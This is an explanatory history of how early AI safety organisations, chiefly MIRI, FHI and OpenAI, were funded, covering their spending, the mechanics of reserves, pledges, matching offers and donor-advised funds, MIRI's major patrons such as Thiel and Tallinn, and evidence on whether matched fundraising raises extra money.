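# How early AI safety organisations were funded

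## The organisations, the kinds of money and the records

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from doing serious harm. Part of it is technical work on making AI systems robust, predictable and faithful to the goals people intend. The rest is research in law, ethics, economics and policy. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy, divided the field this way in its 2015 survey *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The first organisation devoted to the subject was founded in 2000, and the field stayed tiny for about fifteen years. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* estimates that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford did almost all the work in 2014. Together they spent $1.75 million that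 year.

AI research in general had far more money. In 2014 the US National Science Foundation, which funds academic research, spent $185 million through its division for information and intelligent systems, according to a table from AI Impacts. That is about a hundred times what MIRI and FHI spent. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a history of FHI by one of its researchers, wrote that academic funders like research with prestige, a track record and an obvious home in some discipline, and that FHI started with none of these. Much government research money passes through the same kind of academic review, so it was probably just as hard to get. Sandberg also recalls that people who built AI systems doubted there was any real science in AI safety, which gave companies little reason to pay for it. AI Impacts dates the start of industry involvement to 2015, when AI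 safety spending roughly doubled to $3.3 million. In 2016 it reached perhaps $6.6 million, spread over more than 50 organisations. Even so, Coefficient Giving, in a second piece with the same title as its survey, judged AI safety highly neglected, because most of the large and growing field of AI research had other aims.

### Three organisations of very different size

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It began accepting donations in April 2001, after gaining tax-exempt status, and took its present name in January 2013. For most of its first fifteen years it was a very small charity. It spent about $645,000 in 2010 and $948,000 in 2014, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute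 Inc*. In early 2011 its staff told GiveWell (2011), a group that evaluates charities for donors, that its four full-time employees earned between $36,000 and $80,000 a year. Visiting fellows got room and board, and some also got $1,500 a month.

FHI was a research group inside a university. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005, initially for three years. Early on, it had only three salaried researchers besides its director, by Sandberg's account; at its peak, just before the 2020 pandemic, it had around 40 staff. It closed on 16 April 2024. Its yearly income and spending were around £1 million in early 2017, according to Open Philanthropy's grant page *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017).

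OpenAI came later and was much larger. Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded it as a nonprofit in December 2015, according to a federal judge's January 2026 order (*Elon Musk, et al., Plaintiffs, v. Samuel Altman, et al., Defendants*, on FindLaw). In March 2019 it announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which could take money from investors and pay them a capped return.

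The table gives yearly spending in millions of dollars. The figures for MIRI and OpenAI come from their tax filings, with OpenAI's taken from ProPublica's *Openai Inc*. FHI's figures are rougher. The 2014 figure is AI Impacts' joint estimate minus MIRI's spending, and the 2017 figure is £1 million converted at the rate Open Philanthropy used for its grant.

| Year | MIRI | FHI | OpenAI (nonprofit only) |
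|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 0.6 | – | – |
| 2014 | 0.9 | about 0.8 | – |
| 2016 | 1.8 | – | 11.2 |
| 2017 | 2.1 | about 1.2 | 28.7 |
| 2018 | 3.7 | – | 51.5 |
| 2019 | 6.1 | – | 3.3 |
| 2020 | 7.7 | – | 13.0 |

In 2016 OpenAI paid Sutskever, its research director, $1.9 million, more than MIRI's total spending that year. By 2018 OpenAI was spending fourteen times as much as MIRI. The OpenAI nonprofit's reported spending fell sharply in 2019 because OpenAI moved its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into its new for-profit arm, whose costs do not appear in the nonprofit's filings. In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in that arm.

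Only part of OpenAI's money counts as safety funding. Its founders agreed that safety should be "a first-class requirement", but they set out to build advanced AI, and any AI laboratory would have had most of the same costs. In 2016 OpenAI spent well over the $6.6 million that AI Impacts counted for the whole safety field, so that estimate can have included only part of OpenAI's spending.

### What each kind of money lets a charity promise

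A charity that spends $1 million a year, mostly on salaries for ten people, spends about $83,000 a month. If it has $250,000 in reserves (money held back from spending), its runway, or how long it could operate on that money, is three months.

Now a donor gives the charity $250,000 and promises nothing further. This one-time gift doubles the runway to six months. The charity could use it to give one researcher on $100,000 a year a contract for two and a half years, or to keep all ten people for an extra three months. It would be rash to use it to create a permanent post. A windfall is a larger one-time gift that nobody had planned for, and it raises the same problem of how fast to spend.

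Suppose instead that two hundred people each give about $104 a month. These recurring donations also come to $250,000 a year, but less than $21,000 arrives in the first month, and the runway rises only to four months. Any donor can stop at any time, but if ten do, the charity loses only about $1,000 a month and has time to adjust. It can reasonably offer two people open-ended jobs.

A pledge is a stated intention to give in future, and it may or may not be legally binding. If a donor pledges $250,000 a year for four years, the charity can announce $1 million before it has received any money. How much it can promise staff depends on whether it could enforce the pledge, how far it trusts the donor and what conditions apply. For example, Open Philanthropy recommended awards to FHI of up to £13.4 million over three years, but made part of the money conditional on successful hiring. A cautious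 employer in that position makes job offers that lapse if the next instalment does not arrive.

In a matching offer, a large donor promises to add to other people's gifts at a set rate, up to a limit. MIRI had one worth up to $100,000 in the winter of 2005–06 and another worth up to $125,000 in the winter of 2010–11. For the imaginary charity, an offer to match up to $250,000 dollar for dollar could add between nothing and $250,000 to the smaller gifts, so the charity cannot safely count on that money to hire staff until the campaign ends.

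Any of this money can be restricted or unrestricted. A charity may spend unrestricted funds on any part of its work, whereas restricted funds must go to a stated purpose, such as a particular study. A restricted grant of $250,000 might pay two researchers and their costs for a year, but it would not pay the accountant or keep the researchers on after the study ended. Even if the grant brought the charity's bank balance to $500,000, the jobs of staff outside the project would be hardly more secure than before.

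In 2017, most of the Future of Humanity Institute's (FHI's) income came from academic grants, which Open Philanthropy called "lumpy and hard to predict". Its unrestricted reserves were about £327,000, or four months' spending. Open Philanthropy's grant that year included £1 million to raise them to £1.327 million, about sixteen months' spending. Open Philanthropy expected the larger reserves to let FHI make job offers that did not depend on a pending grant application, and assure existing staff that their pay would continue if one grant ended before the next began. FHI also said in its own announcement that the reserves would let it hire more flexibly.

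Some gifts pass through another organisation before they reach the charity. A fiscal sponsor is an existing charity that receives gifts for a project that does not yet have charitable status. A charity called YC.org was OpenAI's fiscal sponsor at the start.

A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity, called the sponsoring organisation. The donor pays money in, takes the tax deduction immediately, and recommends later where the money should go. According to the IRS, the US tax authority, the sponsoring organisation has legal control of the money once it is contributed, and the donor can only give advice. The Congressional Research Service's *Donor-Advised Funds (DAFs)* (2022) notes that sponsors follow this advice with few exceptions. Private foundations, which are charities usually funded by one family or company, must pay out a minimum amount each year, but donor-advised funds have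 no such requirement. So even after a donor has irrevocably put money into a fund, a charity hoping to receive it has no claim on it and no date by which to expect it.

### What the records show and leave out

The main record for the American charities is the Form 990, a yearly public return that covers income, spending, assets and the pay of leading staff. Most tax-exempt organisations must file one. Those with revenue below $200,000 and assets below $500,000 can use a shorter version, as MIRI did for several of its early years, and the very smallest need only confirm that they still exist. ProPublica, a news organisation, extracts the main figures into a public database. Its figures for MIRI begin in 2010, so research on MIRI's first decade requires the original forms.

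In the extracted figures, almost every kind of gift appears on one line, "contributions", whether it is a monthly donation of $20 or a windfall of several million dollars. Revenue is also a poor guide to an organisation's size. MIRI's revenue rose from $7.8 million in 2020 to $25.6 million in 2021, then fell to $1.9 million in 2022, while its annual spending stayed between $5.3 million and $7.7 million.

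The forms contain mistakes too. *SIAI* (2011), a prospective donor's examination of MIRI's returns for 2002 to 2009, found that the 2006 return opened with about $70,000 less than the previous year's figures implied. It concluded that no money was missing and that the charity had probably left some expenses out of one part of the form. The same returns did record a theft of $118,803 in 2009. A single odd number in an early filing is weak evidence until the next year's filing confirms it.

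The biggest gap in the records is who gave the money. Charities report their major donors to the IRS on Schedule B, but they generally do not have to make those names public, according to the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications*. The exceptions are private foundations and names that appear in an application for tax-exempt status. Names sometimes become public anyway. MIRI's 2009 return listed large gifts from several earlier years, and *SIAI* used it to work out how heavily the charity relied on a few people. In *Transparency and Financials*, MIRI also lists everyone who has given at least $500,000, but three of the twelve entries are anonymous investors in the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

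Donor-advised funds also obscure who gave the money. The public sees only totals for each sponsoring organisation and cannot trace a large grant to the person behind it, according to the Institute for Policy Studies' *The Independent Report on DAFs*. The charity receiving the grant usually can. Martin and Layton (2024), in *Donor Anonymity Is Under the Microscope*, cite a finding that only 4.3 per cent of grants from the five largest sponsors in 2020 were anonymous. But outsiders learn the donor's name only if the charity publishes it.

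Accountants' reports help check the totals. MIRI has published reviews for 2012 to 2015 and full audits from 2016. An audit is stricter than a review because the auditor tests the underlying records. The reports appear late, and MIRI planned to publish its report for 2025 in late 2026.

Grant pages give the funder's reasons, and often its doubts, which the tax forms lack. They are less reliable on amounts. Open Philanthropy updated the figure on its page for the large FHI award five times between November 2018 and January 2021. Recipients also don't always spend the full award. Sandberg reports that a large part of the FHI money remained unspent because the philosophy faculty had little capacity to handle hiring and later froze it.

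FHI filed no Form 990, so Sandberg's final report is the fullest account of its income, though he warns that it is neither unbiased nor complete. A footnote divides FHI's funding from 2005 to 2016 among three sources, with shares that add up to 100 per cent, but the main text also describes a project with European Union funding from 2006 to 2008 and $1.8 million in grants to FHI researchers in 2015. The percentages must therefore leave some money out, and they are best taken as a rough picture of the main backers.

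OpenAI's records are unusual because its founders ended up in court. In its 2016 application for tax exemption, OpenAI told the government that it had no plans for joint ventures with for-profit entities and did not plan to develop commercial products, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. Musk's 2024 lawsuit brought out emails, private notes and payment records. They show that he gave about $38 million, first through YC.org and later through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity, a route that the public tax records would not have revealed. The January 2026 order needs some care as a source because the judge was deciding whether the claims against OpenAI could go to trial, and so had to read the disputed evidence in Musk's favour. Neither side contested the amount he gave, but whether he attached conditions to it was still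 in dispute.

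## The patrons who paid for MIRI from 2000 to 2015

In its first two years MIRI depended heavily on Brian and Sabine Atkins, a couple who had founded it with Eliezer Yudkowsky and paid for his research, which was MIRI's main activity. When the couple ran short of money in 2002, MIRI got by on small gifts until the investor Peter Thiel began to support it in the winter of 2005–06. Thiel and a few other wealthy people, several of them from the technology industry, then supplied much of its income for about a decade.

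### The Atkinses' support and how it ended

Yudkowsky and Brian Atkins belonged to a circle of people who looked forward to the Singularity. Emerson (2004) defined the Singularity in *The SIAI Voice*, MIRI's bulletin for supporters, as "the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence". In one email discussion, members argued over whether a gift that brought the Singularity forward by four days would save more lives than the same sum given to the Red Cross. Atkins took part and signed as a director of the new institute.

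MIRI's first stated mission was to create a self-improving "Friendly" AI, meaning one designed to be benevolent. From April 2001, its tax-exempt status allowed American donors to claim a tax deduction. In a notice to supporters, reprinted in Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky invited gifts by cheque, credit card or PayPal and said that MIRI's long-term purpose was to build the first AI more capable than humans.

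The Atkinses paid Yudkowsky a research fellowship of $24,000 a year and let him live rent-free on property they owned. He later guessed that replacing both would cost about $32,000 a year. If they provided that much each year from MIRI's founding until the autumn of 2002, their support was worth roughly $72,000, a quarter of it in housing. They may have given more. Their names do not appear in MIRI's *Top Contributors*, which lists only people who gave at least $5,000 and wanted recognition.

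In November 2002 Brian Atkins announced that "a long series of personal financial issues" had forced the couple to stop donating, though they kept their seats on the board. Yudkowsky (2002) replied in an email, *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*, that an earlier major donor had covered his pay for four more months. After that he would live on his savings, and then look for a job that left him enough energy to do some research, which he said he would count as a failure.

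MIRI still had donations in its main fund, but a voluntary rule prevented it from using most of that money to pay Yudkowsky. Because he was a director as well as an employee, MIRI would pay his fellowship only from gifts that donors had specifically released for that purpose. The rule was a sensible guard against self-dealing, but it meant that he could go unpaid even when the charity had money.

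Yudkowsky did not expect the big foundations to provide funding. He thought most of them had interests too narrow for an unusual project, took many months to decide, and had committee members who were "afraid of looking foolish to each other". He had more hope for small foundations run by one or two founders who could decide quickly, and the most hope for individual donors. The programmer Hal Finney (2002), in *Re*, an email sent later the same day, advised Yudkowsky to list what he had achieved, set goals for the next one to two years, and get a degree, since credentials often counted for more than good ideas.

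Yudkowsky was right about where the money would come from, though it took three years to arrive in quantity. In March and April 2004 MIRI received about $9,200 in gifts, judging by the donor list in Emerson's bulletin. Edwin Evans gave about $7,000 of that. The same bulletin asked supporters to help pay Yudkowsky a "subsistence salary". At the end of the year MIRI had about $32,000, enough to replace the Atkinses' support for one year.

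### Thiel, Tallinn and the other large donors

Thiel co-founded PayPal and made the first outside investment in Facebook. His first recorded support for MIRI was the $100,000 matching offer of the winter of 2005–06. In February 2006, just before the offer closed, he joined MIRI's Board of Advisors, which was separate from the board of directors that governed the charity. MIRI had moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005, much closer to donors like him.

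Thiel described his motives at a MIRI conference in 2009. According to The New Atlantis, he said he had known from a young age that he wanted to be an entrepreneur, and that once he learned about the Singularity it was natural to get on board and "save the world".

Thiel gave $125,000 in 2007, and about $250,000 in the year before February 2011. MIRI puts the Thiel Foundation's total at $1,627,000. Even if he paid the 2005–06 offer in full and the total includes all these gifts, they make up less than a third of it. MIRI's list gives no dates for the rest.

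In 2007 MIRI also received $123,000 from Robert Zahra and $75,000 from Brian Cartmell. Brandon Reinhart, who wrote *SIAI*, found that these two gifts and Thiel's made up most of MIRI's donations that year. He had expected many small donors and was surprised that so few people gave most of the money. He decided to donate anyway, and MIRI now lists him as having given $50,050.

Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped create Skype, took more persuading. MIRI's staff told GiveWell that Tallinn had spent several days searching the Bay Area for someone with a good rebuttal to the charity's ideas. He found no one and became a donor. He and Evans jointly made the $125,000 matching offer in the winter of 2010–11.

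Tallinn's endorsement was useful to MIRI apart from his donations. When Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, remarked that few impressive people explicitly backed MIRI, its staff named Thiel and Tallinn as their two biggest supporters. Karnofsky replied that a conversation with Tallinn might help change his mind, and he and Tallinn corresponded about MIRI that spring.

Evans, one of the most committed patrons, was giving by 2004, and MIRI's tax filings for 2014 and 2015 list him as chairman of the board. Loren Merritt, who developed the x264 video compression software, gave $750,000 in all. Richard Schwall, founder of Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens, gave more than $470,000. Merritt, Schwall and Tallinn were not directors in either year, according to the filings on ProPublica.

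Some later donors came to MIRI through Yudkowsky's writing. From 2010 he published *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, novel-length fan fiction that taught his ideas about clear thinking. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, at least four of the major donors in 2013 had first come across MIRI through the story.

These lifetime totals overstate what the patrons gave by 2015, because they include later gifts and, for most of these donors, matching funds that their gifts drew. Tallinn's total was $1.63 million in April 2026, but an older edition of MIRI's *Top Contributors* listed $1.09 million. Using the older figures where they exist, Thiel, Tallinn, Merritt, Evans and Schwall together account for $4.5 million. MIRI received $6.6 million in donations from 2010 to 2015 alone, so the five supplied at most about two-thirds of everything it had raised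 by then, and probably much less.

### MIRI's accounts

The table gives MIRI's finances in thousands of dollars. The figures from 2010 onwards come from its tax filings. The scattered figures for earlier years come from *SIAI*, Emerson's bulletin and GiveWell's notes. "Reserves" here means net assets, or what the charity owned minus what it owed.

| Year | Total income | Donations | Conference and other programme income | Spending | Reserves at year end | Largest donors |
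|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | – | – | – | – | 32 | Evans gave about three-quarters of donations in March and April |
| 2005 | – | – | – | – | 95 | – |
| 2007 | – | at least 323 | – | – | – | Thiel, Zahra and Cartmell gave most of the donations |
| 2009 | 632 | – | – | – | about 170 | – |
| 2010 | 915 | 756 | 159 | 645 | 440 | Thiel gave about a third of donations |
| 2011 | 946 | 664 | 282 | 956 | 430 | – |
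| 2012 | 1,634 | 1,006 | 295 | 1,314 | 752 | – |
| 2013 | 1,722 | 1,329 | 1 | 702 | 1,778 | – |
| 2014 | 1,128 | 1,238 | 7 | 948 | 2,186 | – |
| 2015 | 1,659 | 1,584 | 22 | 1,653 | 2,257 | – |

Two entries are estimates. The 2009 reserves are the 2010 reserves minus that year's surplus, and Thiel's share in 2010 assumes that the whole $250,000 arrived within the calendar year. In February 2011 MIRI's staff told GiveWell that its income over the past year was between $500,000 and $700,000, and Thiel's gift would have been 36 to 50 per cent of that. According to the tax filing, total income in 2010 was higher than the staff's range, and Thiel's gift was 27 per cent of it.

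MIRI was careful with its limited money. It took in more than it spent every year from 2002 to 2009 except 2008, when it used part of the previous year's surplus. But its reserves stayed small. At the end of 2009 they would have covered about three months of spending at the next year's rate, and at the end of 2011 they covered five months. Reinhart urged it to save enough for a full year of spending.

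MIRI reached that level in 2013, when its reserves more than doubled to about two and a half years of spending. Donations rose by a third that year, while spending fell by nearly half. Much of that fall probably came from MIRI's decision to stop running its annual conference.

### The Singularity Summit

The Singularity Summit was MIRI's only substantial source of income besides donations. MIRI founded the conference in 2006 with Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and held the first one at Stanford University that May. It then ran the event every year until 2012, in the Bay Area or New York, with talks on AI and other emerging technologies.

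The Summit seems to have charged for admission in 2007, although Reinhart wrote that it was free until 2008. The Singularity Institute's announcement, *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA* (2007), advertised tickets at $50. Reinhart's own reading of the tax returns also shows conference income starting in 2007.

MIRI's programme income from 2010 to 2012, presumably nearly all from the Summit, was $736,000, or 21 per cent of its total income. Very little of this was available for research, because the Summit was expensive to run. The 2007 Summit cost about $102,000. The 2010 Summit was the first to make a surplus, and MIRI's staff told GiveWell it was only slightly profitable. Reinhart thought the Summit benefited MIRI more by attracting press coverage and introducing it to potential donors.

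In December 2012 Singularity University, a company that ran courses on new technology, announced that it had bought the Summit. Some supporters welcomed the sale because it would let MIRI concentrate on research. The *Timeline* gives no price, and the price cannot be worked out from MIRI's tax filings. They report $332,000 from "sales of assets" in 2012 and $366,000 in 2013, and some of this may have come from the Summit. But the same line can include investment gains and losses, and in 2014 it showed a loss of $129,000.

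### The theft of 2009

In November 2009 Amy Willey Labenz, who had joined MIRI as an intern two months earlier, discovered that a former contractor had been stealing from it. The contractor took $118,803, equal to about 19 per cent of MIRI's income for the year. Without the theft, MIRI would have ended 2009 with reserves of about $288,000, so it lost roughly two-fifths of them.

The full loss took time to emerge. A police report quoted in *SIAI fundraising*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, recorded an arrest that December over a loss of only $51,000. In the same discussion, a supporter recalled an email in which MIRI's president, Michael Vassar, explained that the charity had trusted the person involved.

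MIRI pressed criminal charges and promoted Labenz to chief compliance officer. Its directors gained online access to the bank accounts and began reviewing transactions at their monthly meetings, according to a commenter on *SIAI* who seemed to know the charity well. MIRI had apparently lacked these basic precautions while handling more than $600,000 a year. It later recovered some of the money through legal action, but the *Timeline* does not give the amount.

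The same commenter mentioned a large turnover on the board. By 2011 its five members were Yudkowsky, Vassar and three major recent donors. Donors have good reason to watch how a charity spends their money, and these donors had just seen some of theirs stolen. But the charity depended on their gifts, and they now also held a majority of the board's votes.

### What the patrons would pay for

The patrons supported work that a conventional grant committee would probably have rejected. In 2002 Yudkowsky had no degree and worked in a field that hardly existed. He also changed direction often. MIRI began developing Flare, a programming language for building AI, in 2001 and cancelled it in 2003 after Yudkowsky decided that he was working on the wrong problem. He later spent years writing essays on how to reason well, which he finished in 2009. The essays would have fit awkwardly within an AI research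 grant, but they helped build LessWrong, where many of MIRI's visiting fellows first heard of the organisation. Staff told GiveWell that the fellowship programme had almost paid for itself through the donations it brought in.

MIRI was also wary of publishing some research. Its staff told GiveWell that ideas useful for building any powerful AI could be dangerous in the wrong hands, and that for the same reason they had doubts about seeking patents or commercial products. Academic funders usually judge applicants by their publications, whereas a patron who already accepted MIRI's argument could be more patient.

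Karnofsky was less patient. He told MIRI's staff in 2011 that he agreed with many of their most controversial views, including that an unfriendly AI could threaten human survival, but he saw little evidence that they had the right team to do anything about it. He asked for achievements that outsiders could recognise as impressive, partly so that MIRI would be accountable to something besides its own intuitions. He developed this criticism at length in a 2012 essay.

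Tallinn and Karnofsky had examined different things. Tallinn had looked for flaws in the argument that advanced AI was dangerous. That was a reasonable way to decide whether the problem deserved money, but it revealed little about whether MIRI could solve it. MIRI's staff accepted much of Karnofsky's criticism and said they were trying to publish more in academic journals. But MIRI could survive without meeting his standard as long as its patrons were satisfied.

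The money was also vulnerable to changes in the patrons' lives. The Atkinses stopped giving because of their personal finances, although they still believed in the work. Patrons could also move on to other projects. When Vassar left MIRI in 2012 to co-found MetaMed, a company that offered personalised medical research to wealthy clients, Thiel put $500,000 into it, twice what he had given MIRI in the year before February 2011. There is no sign that MIRI would otherwise have received the money, but the investment shows that Thiel was interested in MIRI's people as well as its cause.

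### Thiel's change of mind

Thiel came to dislike the direction MIRI and its supporters had taken. *Peter Thiel's second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023) includes part of a talk at the Oxford Union, a debating society, in which he explained why. He said that when he became involved about twenty years earlier, people saw AI as somewhat dangerous but were broadly optimistic. He remembered MIRI as a group that wanted faster technological progress, with a little care.

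By 2015, he said, its members no longer seemed to be pushing AI forward as fast as before, and the group had turned into "some kind of escapist Burning Man camp", after the annual festival in the Nevada desert. He felt that they had gone from transhumanism, the hope of using technology to overcome human limits, to a "Luddite" wish to slow AI down. He saw this confirmed in April 2022, when Yudkowsky wrote in a post that humanity was not going to solve the problem of aligning AI with human goals, and that people should instead try to die "with slightly more dignity".

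MIRI's aims had indeed changed. Until 2006 its mission was to create a Friendly AI itself. By 2013 its main aim was to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence had a positive impact, whoever built it, though MIRI might still build such a system itself. But caution had been part of the project for longer than Thiel suggested. In 2004, before Thiel's first recorded gift, Emerson's bulletin stated that MIRI would not begin any project that might threaten human survival until someone had proved that the result would be good for humanity.

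Later events may also have affected how Thiel remembers 2015. MIRI was then mainly doing mathematical research on how to make AI safe, and Yudkowsky's prominent public campaign to halt advanced AI came in 2023.

Thiel's opinion had not softened by August 2024. In a podcast interview transcribed in *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* (2024), he said he disliked both the "luddites" and the effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. But he thought they were winning the argument about AI.

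Thiel did not say in either conversation when he stopped funding MIRI, or whether he stopped because he had changed his mind. By the end of 2015, MIRI could have managed without him, since its reserves of $2.26 million were larger than the total it credits to his foundation.

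## Matched fundraisers, small donors and monthly giving

Besides its patrons, MIRI had hundreds of smaller donors. It raised much of their money in short fundraisers, in which a patron promised to match what everyone else gave. By 2013 it usually ran two big fundraisers a year, in summer and winter. After 2019 it held no more until December 2025.

### How a drive worked

In a May 2004 bulletin, Emerson asked major donors to pledge a combined $10,000 in matching funds towards Yudkowsky's salary. Once it had the pledges, MIRI planned to open a 90-day drive for smaller gifts. Jason Joachim, who was already giving $150 a month, made the first pledge, of $2,000.

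In MIRI's *Announcing the Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* (2010), Jaan Tallinn and Edwin Evans offered to match every gift dollar for dollar, up to a total of $125,000, until 20 January 2011. MIRI published the offer on 21 December, so American donors could give in whichever tax year suited them. A public counter, marked off in quarters, showed progress towards the goal. Tallinn wrote that he had found no organisation in his part of the world that took the problem as seriously as MIRI did, so "it's worth following them across 10 time zones".

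Supporters then took the appeal to the forum LessWrong. In the comments on *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge*, readers announced gifts, and one pointed out that MIRI was still more than $31,000 short. Another joked that MIRI had found a way to sell "karma" points, which users gain from upvotes. The joke suggests that donors were being upvoted.

Donors gave the full $125,000 in time. With the match, the drive raised $250,000, according to MIRI's *Tallinn-Evans Challenge Grant Success!* (2011). That was about 27 per cent of what MIRI took in during 2010. MIRI offered to list the donors on a public page, with their reasons for giving.

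MIRI repeated the offer that summer, this time with about twenty regular donors jointly funding the $125,000 match. One LessWrong reader complained that the deadline created false urgency but donated anyway. Another was uncomfortable that the donation form had $1,000 already filled in.

### The drives from 2005 to 2018

The table lists drives with known terms or results. A dash means that the figure is unknown.

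| Drive | Matching offer | Amount raised | Donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2005–06 | up to $100,000, from Thiel | apparently $200,000 with the match | – |
| 2007 | at least $200,000, from Thiel | perhaps $270,000 | – |
| Winter 2010–11 | up to $125,000 | $250,000 with the match | – |
| Summer 2011 | up to $125,000 | – | – |
| Summer 2012 | dollar for dollar, with a $150,000 goal | – | – |
| Winter 2012–13 | up to $115,000 | – | – |
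| Winter 2013–14 | from Thiel, at two different rates | reached its goal three weeks early | – |
| Summer 2015 | – | $631,957 | 263 |
| Winter 2018 | several outside schemes | $951,817 with matching | 348 |

The first drive ran from 20 December 2005 to 19 February 2006, and the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* describes it as successful. The 2007 drive was more ambitious and probably failed. Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) announced it that May as a $400,000 matching challenge backed by Thiel. The $400,000 may have been all matching money, or it may have included the gifts to be matched. Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition* quotes a backer, evidently Thiel, who pledged $200,000 and a further $50,000 if donors matched half the challenge within 45 days.

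In 2011 one supporter recalled that the 2007 drive was less than halfway to its goal at the deadline, while another remembered a total of about $270,000. Thiel's recorded gifts for 2007 were only $125,000, which suggests that donors did not give enough for him to match the full amount he had pledged.

In July 2012, partway through its summer drive, MIRI had raised $70,000 of its $150,000 goal, according to *SI's Summer 2012 Matching Drive Ends July 31st* (2012). That winter it sold its annual conference but still asked for donations. *2012 Winter Fundraiser for the Singularity Institute* (2012) explained that the sale would not pay for daily operations because MIRI was putting most of the money into a separate fund for a team working on Friendly AI.

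MIRI used the next winter's drive to seek new large donors. Its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser (2013), announced in *MIRI's December 2013 Newsletter* that Thiel would match ordinary gifts dollar for dollar. He would triple-match gifts from anyone who had previously given less than $5,000 and now gave or pledged at least that much. A first gift of $5,000 would bring MIRI $20,000. Muehlhauser (2014) reported in *MIRI's January 2014 Newsletter* that donors had completed the drive three weeks early.

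A triple match uses up a matching fund three times as fast as a one-to-one match. Thiel gave MIRI $250,000 in that fundraising year. If all of it was matching money, it could match $250,000 in ordinary gifts, but only about $83,000 from new large donors. MIRI presumably accepted this because someone who gives $5,000 once may do so again.

In 2017 MIRI also joined nine other charities in a $1 million matching challenge run by the professional poker player Dan Smith and two other donors, Martin and Tom Crowley, according to *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017). MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019) reports that matching money supplied about 37 per cent of the total raised in the 2018 drive. Smith's campaign provided $229,000 of the matching money, and donors' employers provided more than $62,000.

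### Who the smaller donors were

Most of these donors seem to have been familiar with MIRI's ideas before they gave. In early 2014 MIRI asked nearly everyone who had given more than $3,000 in 2013 how they had first heard of it, and about 35 replied, according to MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014). Twenty-one had found MIRI through Yudkowsky's posts on LessWrong or on Overcoming Bias, an earlier blog, and four through his Harry Potter fan fiction.

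One donor described deciding to give in MIRI's *Donor Story #1* (2014). Discussions on LessWrong had persuaded the donor that Friendly AI was a more pressing problem than other causes. The donor looked at MIRI's papers and checked some facts only after making the decision.

MIRI found it very hard to attract donors who had not already spent a long time with these ideas, so its policy was to steer newcomers towards LessWrong and related communities and wait before asking them for money. This cost little, since Yudkowsky was writing anyway, but it limited the number of potential donors. The 2015 drive attracted 263 people and the 2018 drive attracted 348. MIRI has had 4,872 contributors over its history, according to its list of top donors.

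The average gift was not especially small. Muehlhauser's successor, Soares (2015), reported a summer drive total that works out to about $2,400 per donor. In 2018 the average was about $1,700, excluding matching money. A few large gifts can raise an average considerably, and MIRI published no median for either drive.

The records allow only rough estimates of the share of money that came from gifts under $5,000. Emerson's donor list for March and April 2004 suggests about 24 per cent, but MIRI raised very little in those two months. For the year from March 2013, the records give only an upper limit. MIRI received about $1.66 million, including some donations in kind, and $690,000 of this (42 per cent) came from individuals other than its three largest donors and from their employers. Many of the survey's respondents, who had each given more than $3,000, must be in that group, so the share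 from small gifts was probably well below 42 per cent.

Monthly giving is even harder to measure. Emerson listed five monthly donors who together gave $280 a month, about 6 per cent of the money MIRI raised in those two months. Later tax returns do not show whether this share grew.

### Whether matching adds money

A match can increase a charity's income if it leads either the smaller donors or the large donor to give more than they otherwise would. The headline total does not show how much extra either gave. A drive that raises $250,000 adds nothing to the charity's income if everyone would have given the same sums anyway.

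The economists Dean Karlan and John List tested the effect of matching on smaller donors in *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* (2007). They sent fundraising letters to 50,083 past supporters of a liberal American nonprofit. A randomly chosen third received an ordinary letter. The others received a letter that also offered to match their gift, at a rate of one, two or three dollars for every dollar given. Karlan and List also varied the limit on the matching money and the size of the example gift in the letter.

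Of the people who got the ordinary letter, 1.8 per cent gave, compared with 2.2 per cent of those offered a match. Donations per letter rose from about 81 cents to 97 cents, or 19 per cent, excluding the match itself. The average gift hardly changed, so the offer worked mainly by persuading more people to give. A triple match did no better than a dollar-for-dollar one.

The 19 per cent estimate is fairly imprecise, and nearly all of the effect came from states that had voted for George W. Bush in 2004. MIRI's donors were also very different from people who answer a political charity's letters. But if the same percentage applied to the Tallinn–Evans drive, smaller donors would have given about $105,000 without the offer and only about $20,000 more with it.

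The ordinary letter in this experiment did not mention a large donor, so people offered a match may have responded partly to the news that someone wealthy trusted the charity. Steffen Huck and Imran Rasul examined this in *Matched Fundraising* (2011), using letters to regular visitors to the Bavarian State Opera. Some letters only announced a large gift, while others offered to use the money to match donations. The announcement alone drew the most money from recipients. Matching led them to give less of their own money, because the match was already adding to their gifts. Tallinn's endorsement might therefore have been worth as much to MIRI as his matching offer.

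During the summer 2011 drive, a LessWrong reader raised the remaining question of what the large donor would otherwise have done with the money. The reader asked whether the backers had agreed to throw a giant party with whatever was left and, if not, why they wouldn't just give it to MIRI after the deadline.

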